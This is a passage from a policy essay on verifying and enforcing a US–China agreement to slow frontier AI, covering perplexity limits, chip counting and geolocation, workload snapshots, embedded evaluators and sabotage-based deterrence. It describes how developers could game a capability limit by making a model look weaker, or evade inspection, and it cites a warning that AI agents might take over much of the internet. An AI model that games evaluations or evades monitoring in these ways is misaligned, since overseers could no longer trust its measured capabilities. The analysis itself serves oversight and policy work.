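(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a floor that no developer's model could go below until the developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

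Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a computer can calculate, and it tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and three objections to using them, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hard tasks without making it better at predicting text.

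The last objection is the most damaging, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. A developer could keep to the perplexity limit and still build an excellent automated AI researcher. The limit would also be unusually easy to game, because a developer would only have to make a model look slightly worse than it was. A limit would need several tests, including some of long tasks and AI research, and someone other than the developer would have to run them. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure, so the two leading American companies now disagree mainly about how to limit capabilities.

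### What inspectors could check

In 1972, satellites were enough to check limits on missile silos. No single method would be enough to check limits on AI, because the dangerous calculations may look like any other work in a data centre. Verification would have to begin with the chips and continue inside the companies.

**Counting chips.** Since a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and the memory they use, inspectors could count most new chips at the factory and compare the total with what buyers declare. A large gap would suggest a secret project. Chips that buyers already own would be much harder to count, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have taken into China. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 differ by a factor of two.

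**Locating chips.** Inspectors can narrow down where a chip is by timing its coded reply to a server whose location they know. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the request and reply take 5 milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore gets such a reply, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. This would catch an owner who moved chips abroad but kept them connected. It wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing. A disconnected chip would stop replying, so inspectors would know it was missing but not where it had gone.

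One way to check an agreement to slow down is to inspect data centres. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a site with 100,000 chips needs 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images can show the construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors on the ground can count the machines. A developer could avoid notice by dividing the work among many small sites, but would then have to move a lot of data between them. The building also looks much the same whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

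Inspectors need to know what AI chips are calculating. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

They would not have to examine every chip. If a banned project uses a fraction f of the declared chips, the number of randomly chosen chips that inspectors must examine to catch it with probability p is

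ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f).

If a project uses 1% of a country's chips, inspecting about 300 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of detecting it, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the snapshots and that the project uses declared chips.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder too, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, which uses nearly the same calculations as serving customers. Inspectors might also learn trade or military secrets from the snapshots, so governments would want equipment that could confirm compliance without revealing anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, some based on chips and some on people, but that some of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly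 tested.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can notice things that measuring its chips would not show, such as a better training method or a safety test that managers cut short. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

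Anthropic described its redactions as narrow, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American evaluator's summary of evidence that the company has hidden. China has no comparable scheme, and each government would probably suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Evaluators can show a government that its own companies are keeping their promises, but they don't yet assure a foreign government of this. They also can't see projects that a company hides from them or that someone else runs.

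**Intelligence gathering.** Spies and defectors are the main way to find an undeclared project. A large one needs chips, electricity and hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might talk. But detection may take years, as it did with the Soviet germ weapons programme, where the most important defector came forward 17 years after the ban. A government may also be unable to publish what it knows without exposing its source, which makes it hard to convince allies that the other side has cheated.

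| Method | Could governments use it now? |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | Partly. Manufacturers have records of new chips, but nobody has a full count of existing ones. |
| Locating chips | Partly. Nvidia has built software for it, which customers can choose to use. |
| Inspecting large data centres | Yes, if both governments let inspectors in |
| Checking workloads | No. Researchers have designs and early prototypes. |
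| Embedded evaluators | Yes in two American companies, but not yet across borders |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes, and both governments already do it |

An agreement that relied only on the methods that are ready could limit the number and size of large data centres and require evaluators at every leading company. But it could not reliably limit what a developer did with its permitted chips, which limiting the speed of automated research would require.

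### Enforcement by threat

A government that caught its rival cheating could leave the agreement, as either side could have left the missile treaties. It could also restrict exports. The United States and its allies can withhold chips and chipmaking machines, and China can withhold minerals. These threats are credible because both countries have carried out similar ones, though China may care less about losing chips as its own chip industry grows.

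In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher threat. They expect states to deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to disable its AI project, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Here, though, a state would act to stop a project from succeeding rather than to punish an attack.

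A state could first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. None of this requires a treaty or trust, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this position because data centres are easy to attack and hard to defend.

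*AI 2040: Plan A*, a more recent scenario, has its own version of deterrence. A threat can support an agreement or replace one, and this difference affects each of the problems below.

A state has to detect a dangerous project before it can stop it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that monitoring chips and buildings is a poor way to do this, because a better method might produce a sudden advance without a larger data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can learn a lot from companies with thousands of employees and imperfect security. That is true today, but companies that improve their security against thieves will also become harder to spy on.

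False alarms may be as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the projects a government watches are close to superintelligence, and that its spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. The missile gap and the German bomb suggest that governments can overestimate their rivals for years.

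Rivals would also have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI that does AI research without people, since this could produce superintelligence very quickly. But companies are automating research gradually, and no obvious line separates the quarter or so that Claude already leads at Anthropic from a half or three quarters. A rival may start a war over an ordinary coding tool if it attacks early, or may be too late if it waits. Defenders of the idea answer that deterrence can work without an exact line, since governments avoid the worst cyberattacks even though nobody knows precisely how damaging one would have to be to start a war. But governments have had decades to learn those limits, and might have only months with AI.

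Escalation is the most serious problem. A developer that loses a training run to sabotage can usually restart from a saved copy, so the attacker would have to keep sabotaging the project or escalate. There is little reason to expect a single cyberattack to cause a much longer delay than OpenAI's own pauses, which totalled less than a month. Bombing a data centre might delay the project by a year, but it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to clarify the order of escalation in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help limit a war that had started, but they might also make an attack more tempting by making it seem less terrible.

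An agreement would reduce all three problems but not remove them. Inspectors would provide better evidence than spies alone, the text would define a breach, and a country could respond to one with trade measures long before it considered force. Without an agreement, deterrence depends on frightened officials guessing correctly about a secret project, and I don't expect them to do so reliably.

### The objections to slowing down

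No verification system would catch every small project that broke an agreement, but a hidden one would have limited compute. The United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, so if China secretly devoted a tenth of its chips to a banned project, that project would have a hundredth of America's compute. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gap amounts to a lag of about 3.2 years (ln 100 / ln 4.2). Copied methods would shorten the lag, as they already have, but the United States would probably still have time to respond.

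China would be in a much worse position. A secret American project that used a tenth of America's chips would have as much compute as all of China. On these figures, China has more to fear from cheating than America does, although American politicians usually worry about Chinese cheating. Chinese negotiators could reasonably insist on strict inspections in Texas and Virginia.

**People would lose the benefits of AI.** Amodei feels this strongly, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If each year of delay led to 10 million deaths, that would be about 0.12% of the world's population. Even counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects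 safety work during that year to halve it should readily accept the delay, but someone who thinks the extra time would change nothing should not. Pacing would also leave existing models in use, and doctors and researchers have hardly begun to take advantage of them.

Limits on AI development could protect the companies that are already ahead, depending on the kind of limit. A limit on how fast developers may improve their models preserves the leader's lead for as long as it lasts, whereas a limit on how capable models may become lets followers catch up while the leader waits. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would therefore disadvantage competitors less than a pure speed limit, though the cost of proving that a model is safe would still favour rich companies. Legislators could reduce that cost by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A harder concern to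 answer is that companies might use a permitted safety agreement to fix prices or divide up customers, so a government should set the limits instead of leaving the companies to negotiate them.

If only democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would benefit. Democracies would lose their lead in three to seven months, going by the measured gap between the best models. This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by one side, but a much weaker one against a mutual slowdown, which would leave the gap about the same. Even a perfect agreement on frontier models would not stop a government from using existing AI to watch and control its citizens. People who fear repression more than losing control of AI may think that only a large democratic lead can help, and inspections would not address their concern.

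### How much time an agreement would need

Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable. The time a speed limit would add depends on when it starts. A limit that halved the speed of development would double whatever time was left, so starting it with one year left would add one year.

| Months until the limit takes effect | Extra months if general AI was 24 months away | Extra months if it was 36 months away |
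|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 6 | 18 | 30 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 30 | 0 | 6 |

Every month of negotiation therefore shortens the delay an agreement could provide by a month. The talks that led to the 1972 missile agreements took two and a half years, even though satellites could already count the weapons. If AI talks took as long, the agreement would gain no time in the shorter case and only six months in the longer one. Hassabis expects general AI in two to three years. On that forecast, a limit would have to be in place within about one to two years to gain even 12 months.

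Other obstacles are unlikely to provide the extra time needed. Safety laws, government review and OpenAI's pauses have each delayed American developers' research by at most a few weeks, and chip controls delay only China. Local opposition to data centres will take effect mainly from 2027, and nobody can count on an investment slump.

Technical difficulty is the only obstacle that might delay general AI long enough for negotiators to write a careful treaty and thoroughly test the equipment for verifying it. They will have time if general AI takes until the 2030s, but AI has improved so quickly in 2026 that it would be reckless to rely on this.

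The two governments could save time by starting with what they can already check. Within months they could declare their largest data centres, place evaluators in every leading company, begin counting new chips and agree on which incidents to report. Meanwhile, they could negotiate limits on automated research, and engineers could finish the equipment for checking workloads. American companies could also slow down first, but Chinese developers would catch up if the delay lasted more than a few months. Amodei warned in September that a group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, or by some point between March and September 2027. As of early December, the two governments had not said publicly which incidents their new channel was for.
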